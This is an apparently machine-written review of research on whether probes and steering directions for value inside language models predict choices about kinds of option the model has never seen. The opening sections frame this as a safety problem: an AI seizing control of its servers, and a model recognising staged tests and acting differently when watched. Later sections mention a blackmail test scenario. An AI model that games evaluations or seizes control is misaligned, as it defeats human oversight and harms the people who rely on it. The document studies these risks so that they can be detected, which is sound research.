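# Whether neural networks' internal value representations extend to unseen kinds of options

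## What does it mean for a network to value an option it has never been offered?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Many networks choose between options, where an option is anything a network could choose or bring about, such as a task, an outcome or a course of action. For example, a game-playing agent picks a move, and a language model (a network that produces text) can pick which of two tasks to carry out. Before choosing, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers can predict some choices from these numbers and can sometimes change a choice by altering them. Most of this work concerns kinds of option the network has already encountered, and it is much less settled whether these findings also hold for kinds it has never encountered.

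The question matters in practice because some options are too dangerous to offer as a test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI system would take irreversible control of the computers it runs on. The developer could find out by giving the system a real chance to do so, but if it took control, there could be no second test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Predicting behavior without such a test is sometimes possible. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob would not commit murder given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Developers have less evidence for such predictions about an AI system. Testing also faces obstacles other than danger. Nobody can yet show a system a world in which someone really has cured cancer, and tasks that take many months are too slow to test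 in large numbers. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems become more capable, because more situations then contain a dangerous option.

A developer could stage a fake opportunity instead. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may recognise the staging, in which case the developer learns only how it behaves when an opportunity is staged. This is why developers want to look inside the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list predicting how models will act in unseen situations among the goals of their field, which studies the computations inside networks. For safety, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* emphasises a system's motivation to reject dangerous actions as such, more than its concern for long-term outcomes. On that view, a developer needs to know how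 the network evaluates the act of seizing control, and its ranking of possible futures is a less direct guide.

### Activations, features and directions

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it, so the list at any depth is the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Researchers commonly look there for a record of value, often at the last token of the text that describes an option.

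A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is about mathematics" or "gives power". Barez and colleagues also require that the activations that go with the property influence what the network does. They add that networks may track properties humans have no word for, so someone who tries to work out a new option's features from its description may miss the ones the network uses to sort options.

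The list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is a line in that space, and position along it can encode how strongly a feature is present. According to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature is encoded this way, and the list of activations is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The weak version makes this claim for only some features. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is closer to the weak version. Networks also appear to represent more features than they have axes, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and measuring along one direction also picks up traces of other features.

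### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To build one for value, researchers collect options whose value they have already measured, record the activations for each one, and choose the weights that bring the sum closest to the measured values. Then they test the probe on options they left out.

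If an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) and no constant, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Researchers can also use a direction to steer the network, by adding some multiple of it to the activations while the network is running and watching whether behaviour changes. Adding twice the probe's direction moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.6. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so only an experiment can show whether the network now chooses differently.

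Researchers need both operations because a probe can find information that the network no longer uses. A layer may compute a property for some early purpose, and the result may persist in the activations even though no later layer uses it.

The best direction for reading value from a network's activations is not always the best direction for pushing them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines this difference. Suppose one activation equals an option's value plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But good and bad options differ, on average, only in the first activation, so a push that imitates a real rise in value would raise the first and leave the second unchanged. A push along the probe's direction would also lower the second, which has nothing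 to do with value. A weak steering result from a good probe may therefore mean only that the researchers pushed in the wrong direction.

### Cold or good

A network could represent an ice cream as cold or as good. A descriptive representation, such as "cold", encodes what an option is like. An evaluative representation, such as "good", encodes how favourable the option is to the network and helps to drive its choice. A favourable option is one that the network tends to pick over others; the term does not imply feeling.

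A representation of what an option is is easy to confuse with a representation of how much the model values it. If a model nearly always prefers mathematics, a probe that has only learned to detect mathematics will predict its choices well. Changing the circumstances can separate the two, which is why Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, look for a direction that follows a model's preferences as they shift from one prompt to another. If the model is told to play a character who loathes mathematics, its representation of "is about mathematics" should stay the same, while its evaluative representation of the same task should drop. A representation of "most people would call this good" is also descriptive, though this is harder to notice. Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to represent other people's verdicts,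 which may or may not influence what the models themselves choose.

A value signal is any internal quantity that tracks how favourable an option is to the network in its present context, whether or not the network's choice depends on it. This looser term is useful when nobody has yet shown whether the quantity affects the choice.

### From choices to numbers

To fit a probe for value, researchers first need a number for each option. Networks don't provide these numbers, so researchers usually derive them from many choices between pairs of options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a language model two statements about the world, for example that it receives a pet parrot or that AIs gain the legal right to own property. They ask which state it would prefer and allow only "A" or "B" as the answer. They present each pair in both orders, since a model may favour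 whichever option comes first, and turn the answers into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other. This method measures stated preferences, while Gilg and colleagues use revealed preferences, taken from the tasks that a model picks.

Next comes a model of choice named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who introduced the approach in 1927. It treats the utility of an option x as a random quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μx and variance σx². On each occasion the option with the higher draw wins. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and the probability that x wins is

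P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has mean 1.2, y has mean 0.2, and both have variance 0.5. The means differ by 1, the variances add up to 1, and the square root of 1 is 1. So the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. With variances of 2 each, the same gap in means would give Φ(0.5), about 69%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the recorded choices, and the mean it finds for an option is that option's fitted utility.

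The means affect this formula's predictions only through their differences, so adding 10 to every mean changes no prediction. A fitted utility of zero therefore does not mark the point where an option turns from good to bad. An option's utility is high or low only relative to the others in the set.

The fitted utilities can predict a network's choice between two options it was never asked to compare. This is useful because the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues use form 124,750 pairs, far more than it is practical to ask about. But the fitted utilities cannot provide a value for an option that appeared in no comparison, because each option has its own mean, which can be estimated only from choices involving that option.

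A probe can score options the network has never been offered. Once researchers have fitted its weights on options with known utilities, they can feed the network a description of any other option, record the activations and compute a weighted sum. This always produces a number, whether the description is of a plan to seize a power station, a crossword clue or gibberish. Getting a score is therefore no evidence that it corresponds to anything in the network's choices, and how far to trust it depends on how the new option differs from the old ones.

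### Four grades of novelty

Options can be new to a network to very different degrees.

1. A new instance of a familiar kind. A model that has chosen among thousands of algebra problems gets another one, with different coefficients.
2. A new combination of familiar features. The model has often chosen for or against tasks in verse, and for or against tasks about tax law. Now someone offers it a limerick that explains a tax deduction. Both features have counted in its choices before, though never together, and a preference for each need not add up to a preference for the pair (many people like coffee and garlic).
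3. A new kind that familiar features can describe. An assistant that has only ever answered questions receives the passwords to a company's servers, and with them the option of locking the owners out for good. No earlier choice resembles this one. From its training text, however, the network has features for power, for permanence and for acting against someone's wishes. Those features may have served only to describe things until now, and it is an open question whether they carry any weight in the network's own choices.
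4. An option that turns on a feature the network lacks. An agent learns to play in mazes where every door reopens. Then it meets a door that locks behind it permanently, with a red bolt to mark the difference. Nothing in training depended on red bolts, so the layers that settle the agent's choice may carry no trace of one. Both doors then produce the same activations in those layers, and any probe there will give them the same score, whatever its weights.

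How unfamiliar an option is to a network depends on the features that network has, not on the terms researchers use to describe the option. For example, a large language model has been trained on a lot of text about irreversible decisions, while the maze agent's training never required it to represent irreversibility.

### New to the probe and new to the network

An option can also be new only to the probe used to measure value. It is new to the probe if researchers left out its kind when they fitted the probe's weights. It is new to the network if the network never encountered that kind of option in training, or could never act on it. Gilg and colleagues test their task-preference probe by leaving out whole topics during fitting and then scoring tasks on those topics. These topics are new only to the probe, because the language model had already encountered them.

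An option can be new to the probe alone or new to the network as well. In the first case, the network may have learned the option's value during training, and the probe only has to find where that value is represented. In the second, the network must first compute a value for an option it wasn't trained on. Success in the first case is somewhat encouraging for the second, because it suggests that the network represents value in the same format across different kinds of option. It doesn't show that the network would represent the value of an unfamiliar kind of option in that format.

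The less demanding test, which only keeps a kind of option out of the probe's fitting set, is also much easier to run, because researchers choose that set themselves. Few researchers control a language model's training text, which covers much of the public internet. Barez and colleagues point out how hard it has become to keep even known test questions out of that text. Showing that a language model has never encountered a kind of option is harder still. Researchers who train a small agent themselves can leave that kind of option out of its environment.

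### Never chosen, never offered, never represented

Researchers may have plenty of evidence about an option that a network has never chosen. If the network has turned down a task in every comparison, they know that the task ranks low, but not how low. In the Thurstonian model, the best-fitting mean for an option that always loses falls without limit unless researchers constrain the fit.

An option that the network has never been offered leaves no such record. Saying that the network values it means that the network would pick it over certain alternatives if it had the chance. Similarly, calling a glass fragile means that it would break if dropped, and a physicist could establish this about a glass that has never been dropped by examining its structure. People who hope to read a network's values from its internals are looking for a present fact about the network that likewise settles, or at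 least makes likely, what it would choose.

A network can represent an option it has never been offered. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that seize power, so a model may represent such an act in detail without ever having been able to carry it out. It may even compute an evaluation of the act whenever the subject comes up. But that evaluation could concern the characters in the story, or what a reader would think of them, and have little to do with what the model would do if it had the access needed to seize power.

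When the network does not represent an option at all, even this much is missing. The conditional claim can still be true, since the maze agent will do something when it reaches the bolted door. But the agent will treat it as an ordinary door, so its choice will reveal no attitude to being locked in. Researchers disagree about whether there is any value to read from the network before it encounters such an option.

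## Do language models carry an internal signal of how much they value an option?

Researchers have found several possible value signals inside language models by studying the choices models make, stories about emotions, opinions on public policy and attempts at mathematics problems. It is unclear whether these are all the same signal, and some of what researchers call "value" concerns a model's chances of success more than its preferences.

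### Probes fitted to choices

The most direct way to look for such a signal starts with a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500. Eighteen of the models are open, meaning that anyone can download them and record their activations. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and the researchers also scored them for how much power they would give an AI. Larger models chose more consistently. A model is inconsistent if, for example, its preferences form a cycle, where it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

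To look for these preferences inside a model, the researchers showed it one outcome at a time. They then fitted linear probes that map the model's activations to each outcome's mean and variance in the Thurstonian formula. They used these values to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose, and compared the predictions with its actual choices. The probes were more accurate in larger models and in deeper layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fitted utilities.

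A 2026 follow-up, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, applies the same approach to conversations. Researchers showed each model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. The philosopher Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that probes on twelve open models predicted these choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices.

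A probe with several thousand weights can reproduce almost any 500 numbers, so only its performance on held-out data counts as evidence. Holding out pairs is a weaker check than holding out whole outcomes, because both members of a held-out pair may have appeared in training pairs. Gilg and colleagues, who probe for choices between tasks, hold out whole tasks. The probes may also be detecting what people would prefer rather than what the model values, since nearly everyone would choose the kayak over the asteroid.

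### The missing neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question what forced choices measure. They re-examine a result from *Utility Engineering*, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle option in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal.

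Khan and colleagues also found similar instability when they gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or asked for a number in place of the answer's text. These changes often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between human respondents in different countries. They conclude that the answers result largely from how the question is asked. If so, a probe fitted to such answers may predict little beyond how a model responds to one style of question.

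Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In tests of GPT-4o and its smaller version, they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question inside long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. When a model answers "A" whichever option comes first, they interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted after this averaging predict held-out choices better.

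So the forced format can record some indifference. But none of these variations offers a neutral answer, so the main objection remains. A model with no real preference between two options could still break ties the same way every time, and the fitted utilities would then show a firm preference. The neutral answer may be misleading too. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so "No preference" may be a trained reply, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny a preference that its choices display. The two teams also measured different things. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while the ten-to-one figure comes from curves fitted to choices involving different numbers of lives. Khan and colleagues do not reject such surveys entirely, and they accept that preferences may be stable in narrow cases. Their objection seems strongest for close or sensitive comparisons,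 and a neutral option probably would not erase a preference as lopsided as that for a kayak over an asteroid.

Newer models also make consistent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 model-subject pairs. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found a partial link when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

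### Emotion directions and a ranking of activities

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic derived emotion directions from stories rather than choices. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate", they had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get one direction per emotion, they averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

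Next, the researchers listed 64 activities, some helpful or engaging and others unsafe, and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion directions at the words that named the activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo scores at r = 0.71 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and activation along the "hostile" direction at r = −0.74.

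Nobody had fitted these directions to choices, so the correlations are stronger evidence than the same correlations would be from a probe trained on choices. But defrauding pensioners is hostile whoever does it, so a representation of how hostile an option is, rather than how much the model values it, would also correlate with the ranking.

The researchers therefore tried steering. They added 35 of the directions, one at a time, to the words describing half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously tied with an unsteered one would be chosen over it about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain, and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Directions that correlated more strongly with the original ranking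 also shifted the ranking more when added (r = 0.85 across the 35).

The emotion directions are essentially differences of averages, which may have helped with steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which covers truthfulness and sentiment, reports that the best steering direction was closer to a plain difference of averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

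The steering result makes it likely that these representations influence the model's choices, but it is less clear what they represent. Adding the "blissful" direction to the words "format data into tables" may simply make the model process them as a description of a blissful activity, and it would be unsurprising for the model to choose that over an ordinary one. The same directions also represent the emotions of users and of characters in stories, so a high reading may not be about the assistant. Williams also points out that in a test where the model could blackmail someone, adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness alone did not determine the model's behavior.

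Williams argues that the evidence so far does not distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. For predicting choices, the difference between pleasure and preference hardly matters, since either could drive a choice. It matters much more whether the evidence reflects value judgements or role-play, because a model could judge that an act is good, or represent a character as delighted by it, and still not choose it.

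### Steering that leaves no trace in the text

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) kept the text constant so that differences in wording could not explain a model's choice. The model first "visits" two places with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and writes a few sentences on each visit without steering. The researchers then run the same text through the model again and add a valence direction during the passages about one zone. This direction is the average activation for passages about states such as contentment and relief, minus the average for states such as dread and frustration. They switch the steering off before the model chooses which zone to continue in, so the conditions differ only in the cache, where the model stores intermediate results from earlier text.

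In five of the seven open models, positive steering made the treated zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so, in proportion to the dose. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. The effects reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, which suggests that steering did more than make the models more likely to output one label. In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool that cancels steering, and did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions.

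Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The link between hidden valence and choice was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It grew mainly during preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, while the valence direction itself barely changed. Training seems to have given an existing descriptive representation an evaluative role by connecting it to the model's choices.

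Steering seems to mark the zone itself as good or bad for anyone. When the researchers rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as before. It also shifted the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. These results fit a value attached to the option, but they also fit a general belief that Zone K7 is a nice place.

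### Good and true

A value probe may also measure how much a model agrees with a statement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, position along this line correlated with the model's stance at r = 0.892.

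Pushing activations along the line also affected tasks other than giving opinions. It made the model more inclined to call news headlines positive and shifted its choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on its choices between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged whether single words were positive or negative, position on the line correlated closely with position on an axis derived from that task (r = 0.964). When it judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the correlation with an axis for true and false was even higher (r = 0.995). Lu and colleagues call their line the valence-assent axis and report one in all eight models they tested.

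Steering along the axis could also corrupt the model's reasoning. The model generated the justification that i comes before h in the alphabet when it was steered to agree with the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary.

If "good" and "true" are hard to separate, a high score on a value probe is ambiguous. If the sentence "The AI takes control of the power station" scores high, the model may favour that outcome or may merely treat the sentence as plausible. Statements that are true and bad ("Smallpox killed millions of people") or false and good ("Malaria no longer exists") would help to tell these apart, because a probe that tracks value should score them the opposite way from one that tracks truth.

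The near-perfect correlation overstates how closely the two axes align. If activations in the alphabet task differ mainly along a single line, from "right" to "wrong", then positions along almost any two axes that are not perpendicular to that line will rise and fall together. Two axes can therefore correlate at 0.995 on this task and still point in quite different directions. Lu and colleagues say their axis is not identical to the ones derived from individual tasks.

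A simpler interpretation is that part of what the tasks share may be a readiness to say yes, because the axis comes from the last token before the answer. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the facts, which fits this interpretation. The utility probes may be less prone to this problem because they use descriptions of outcomes without a yes-or-no question.

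### Expecting to succeed

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons", where a neuron is a single number in the list of activations. They take the word "value" from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. There the value of a situation s is the reward r that the system can expect from it:

V(s) = E[r | s]

In the experiments, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so V(s) is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

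Xu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate this probability from activations. They then discarded its least important inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough to keep its accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a problem the language model goes on to solve gets a higher score than one it fails, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the language model began its answer, accuracy averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 from question length alone. By the end of the answer, accuracy mostly stayed above 0.8.

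Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a model that normally solves 75.2% of a set of math problems. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average over four layers, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the neurons in one of these layers had little effect on tests of factual recall. The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but not necessarily because they carry an estimate of success. The researchers caution that these neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and removing those could do more general damage.

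Even a perfect estimate of success would not show which task a model prefers. Suppose a model can attempt an easy problem, which it solves 90% of the time, or a hard one, which it solves 50% of the time. The value neurons' estimate would be higher for the easy problem. But if the model chooses as though solving the hard problem were worth three times as much, it picks the hard one, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is greater than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, a model may be almost certain to succeed at writing a convincing phishing email and still refuse to write it. Expected success can be part of a preference, but how much success is worth has to be determined separately.

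*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a related direction in the model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current strategy is to work. The direction distinguishes correct from corrupted code and confident from hesitant statements. Steering towards the high end makes the model correct itself less.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer to preference, because it concerns things that initially had no worth. The researchers trained models to navigate mazes where one neutral emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. Williams reports that in a small Qwen model, the directions for rewarded and penalised paths were nearly opposite after training. The rewarded direction was also more active when the model answered unrelated questions correctly, and adding it made the model more confident and less likely to refuse. Adding it had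 the same effects in models that had not been trained on the mazes, so training seems to have placed the emojis on a scale that already existed. The researchers interpret that scale as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Such an estimate concerns the model's current situation, and it may or may not rank options the model has yet to take.

### One signal or several

Researchers have compared few of these directions with one another. In the available comparison, the maze researchers measured the angle between their axis and the main axis along which emotion directions vary, from unpleasant to pleasant. Williams reports a cosine of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the two axes are probably related but far from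 identical.

In all of these studies, a fairly simple function of the activations, usually position along one line, predicts a choice, a verdict or a success. Except for the utility probes, the evidence also includes interventions that change behaviour. Most of the material, such as kayaks, spreadsheets, abortion and algebra, is thoroughly familiar to a language model. The zones and the maze emojis had no value at first, but gained it from an emotional state that the researchers added or from rewards during training. None of the studies tests whether a direction found with familiar options predicts choices about a kind of option that the network has never encountered.

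## Does a value signal carry over to kinds of task it was not fitted on?

Gilg and colleagues have come closest to testing whether a value signal carries over to new kinds of task. They fitted linear probes to the choices of two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, and then used the probes to score tasks from topics left entirely out of the fitting. The probes still predicted the models' preferences well.

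### From choices to a probe

The 6,000 tasks come from five public collections and include real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and had to pick one and carry it out. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices with the Thurstonian method.

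An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives more detail on how Gemma's preferences were measured. The project used about 15 comparisons per task and favoured pairs whose estimated utilities were close. Three repeats of the whole measurement gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals, so the preferences are at least stable. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

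To fit the probe, the researchers showed the model each task alone, with no mention of a choice, and recorded the activations at the marker that closes the user's message. Gemma has 5,376 activations there, and the fitting set contained only 4,000 tasks. To keep the probe from simply memorising the utilities, the researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

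Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where μᵢ is the fitted utility of task i, hᵢ is the list of activations for that task, and α controls how heavily large weights count against the fit. The researchers used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and kept the last 1,000 for testing, with utilities from a separate round of choices. They call the resulting list of weights w the preference vector.

On the test tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at r = 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A probe with a correlation this high can still mispredict many individual choices. In the earlier write-up, a Gemma probe with r = 0.86 identified the preferred task in 77% of pairs. The ceiling was about 87%, because the fitted utilities do not match the choices perfectly.

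### Leaving out a topic

A language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on 13 of them, scored the tasks in the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. With the predictions for all topics pooled, the scores correlated with utility at 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in utility that the scores account for. Leaving out the topic lowers that share slightly for Gemma (from about 75% to 70%) and rather more for Qwen (from 89% to 76%).

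Pooling the predictions makes the test harder in one respect, because the probe has to rank the tasks within the left-out topic and also score that topic roughly correctly relative to the others. For harmful requests, that means scores near the bottom. But the pooled correlation does not show how well the probe does each of these. A probe that gave every harmful request the same low score and every mathematics problem the same high score could still reach a respectable correlation. The left-out topics also resemble some of the topics used for fitting. With harmful requests left out, the fitting set still contained security and legal questions and sensitive creative writing, some of which a model may avoid for similar reasons.

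The harmful end of the ranking is also the hardest to measure. In the earlier write-up, repeating the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave r = 0.915 on held-out tasks overall, but the probes did poorly on safety-related topics. They did better on these topics when fitted without them, probably because the model refused about a third of the harmful requests, which made the utilities fitted to those requests unreliable as training data for the probes.

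Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on Gemma to predict utilities, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. Each new probe used a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on held-out tasks from familiar topics, but on topics left out of the fitting, accuracy fell sharply as soon as the original direction was removed. They conclude that the later probes rely on features specific to particular topics.

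So several probes can do equally well on familiar kinds of task and very differently on an unfamiliar kind, which means we can't use their accuracy on familiar tasks to predict which one will still work. The original direction works across these 14 topics, but it may likewise fail on a kind of task that resembles none of them.

All 14 topics were new only to the probe, because both models had encountered them in training. The correlations of 0.834 and 0.872 are therefore compatible with two kinds of network. One computes how favourable a task is by applying a general rule to the task's features, while the other has learned a separate value for each familiar kind of task. If either network records its values along one line, a probe fitted on 13 topics would predict preferences on the fourteenth. The two networks would differ on a kind of task that training never covered. The general rule would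 still produce a value that the probe could read, but a network with only separate values would have none to record, so the probe's score would depend on whatever activations the task description happened to produce.

### How much a description gives away

A probe could also predict preferences by detecting what a task is about. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that summarises its content. This probe has no access to the activations of the model that makes the choices, so it can predict that model's preferences only as far as they follow from the text. For both Gemma and Qwen, probes on the model's own activations predicted preferences better than the encoder probe did, and the gap widened when a topic was left out of the fitting data.

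The size of that lead depends a great deal on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* compared three sources of activations for predicting Gemma's preferences on left-out topics:

| Source of the activations | Correlation on left-out topics |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma after post-training (the model making the choices) | 0.82 |
| Gemma after pretraining only | 0.63 |
| A small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.35 |

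Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. On these figures, the content of a task seems to explain little of the preference, but they rely on an encoder with only 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One reader objected that this was an unfair comparison and suggested the much larger Qwen3 encoder. The author agreed and tried it, and it came close to the pretrained model's performance. That reduces the advantage of the post-trained model's activations from 0.47 to about 0.2.

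Evidence from early layers also suggests that much of the ranking follows from fairly shallow properties of the text. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe on the second of Gemma's 62 layers already reached r ≈ 0.6 on held-out tasks. A layer that early probably encodes little more than the wording of the request. The correlation then rises smoothly and levels off in the middle layers, with no point at which a value signal suddenly appears.

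The pretrained model's 0.63 is puzzling for a different reason, because a model that has only learned to predict text does not choose between tasks the way an assistant does. The earlier write-up gives two possible explanations. Pretraining may teach a model to represent what the character it is currently writing would value, and the assistant may later reuse those representations. Alternatively, the pretrained model may have rich descriptive features that correlate with value but play no part in choice, much as an animal might represent "this action leads to food", and post-training could then connect those features to choice. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments on successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, the valence direction existed before it had much influence on choices, which fits the second explanation better.

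Even the remaining advantage of about 0.2 might not come from the post-trained model's own preferences. Post-training may teach a model to gather information about a request at the marker where its own turn begins, which is where this version of the probe took its reading. The activations there would then summarize the task better. The author accepted that the comparison could not rule this out. The same reader proposed a better comparison, in which probes fitted on each model's activations are used to predict the other model's preferences. If each model's activations predicted its own preferences best, a better summary could not be the whole explanation. This test would need two models with different preferences, but current models have similar ones.

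### Changing the preference and keeping the task

The descriptive explanation is easier to test when the task stays the same and the preference changes. Gilg and colleagues put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often the model chose the task. On tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95, and the result held for both models.

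That figure overstates how well the probe does, because half of the prompts make a task more attractive and half make it less so, and a probe that only gets the direction right each time will produce a high correlation. The earlier write-up reports a correlation of 0.65 across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt. It also includes a more demanding check, in which Gemma's preferences were measured again under each prompt and new utilities were fitted. The new utilities barely correlated with the original ones (r = 0.11), but the original probe, applied to activations recorded under the new prompt, predicted the new utilities at r = 0.63.

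Some prompts gave the model two conflicting preferences without establishing which should take priority. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, then give it a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's output still correlated with changes in the model's choices on these tasks (r = 0.88). When the prompt mentioned only the subject, and the task embedded that subject in an unrelated type of work, the correlation was 0.86.

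In a finer test, the researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence between versions. For example, one version ends by saying that the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and another says the character finds them painfully dull. For each pair, the researchers compared the probe's readings on 50 tasks and checked whether the task that matched the edited sentence ranked first. On Gemma, it ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second to a similar task in the other four. On Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem.

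Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to such an edit. This seems too strong, because the edited sentence is part of the text and a network could represent it like any other. The mention of TED talks cannot explain the result, since both versions mention them. But a feature such as "this character enjoys the subject of this task" would produce the same pattern, and that feature is descriptive unless the network also uses it to choose.

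The cheese and biography tests are evidence against the idea that the network has only fixed values for familiar kinds of task. Gemma wasn't trained to love cheese, so it has to work out the new preference from the prompt, and the probe can read the result. This is the closest the study comes to testing an option whose value is new to the network, but the prompt still supplies that value in words. An assistant that suddenly had the passwords to a company's servers would have no such description of how much it enjoys locking people out.

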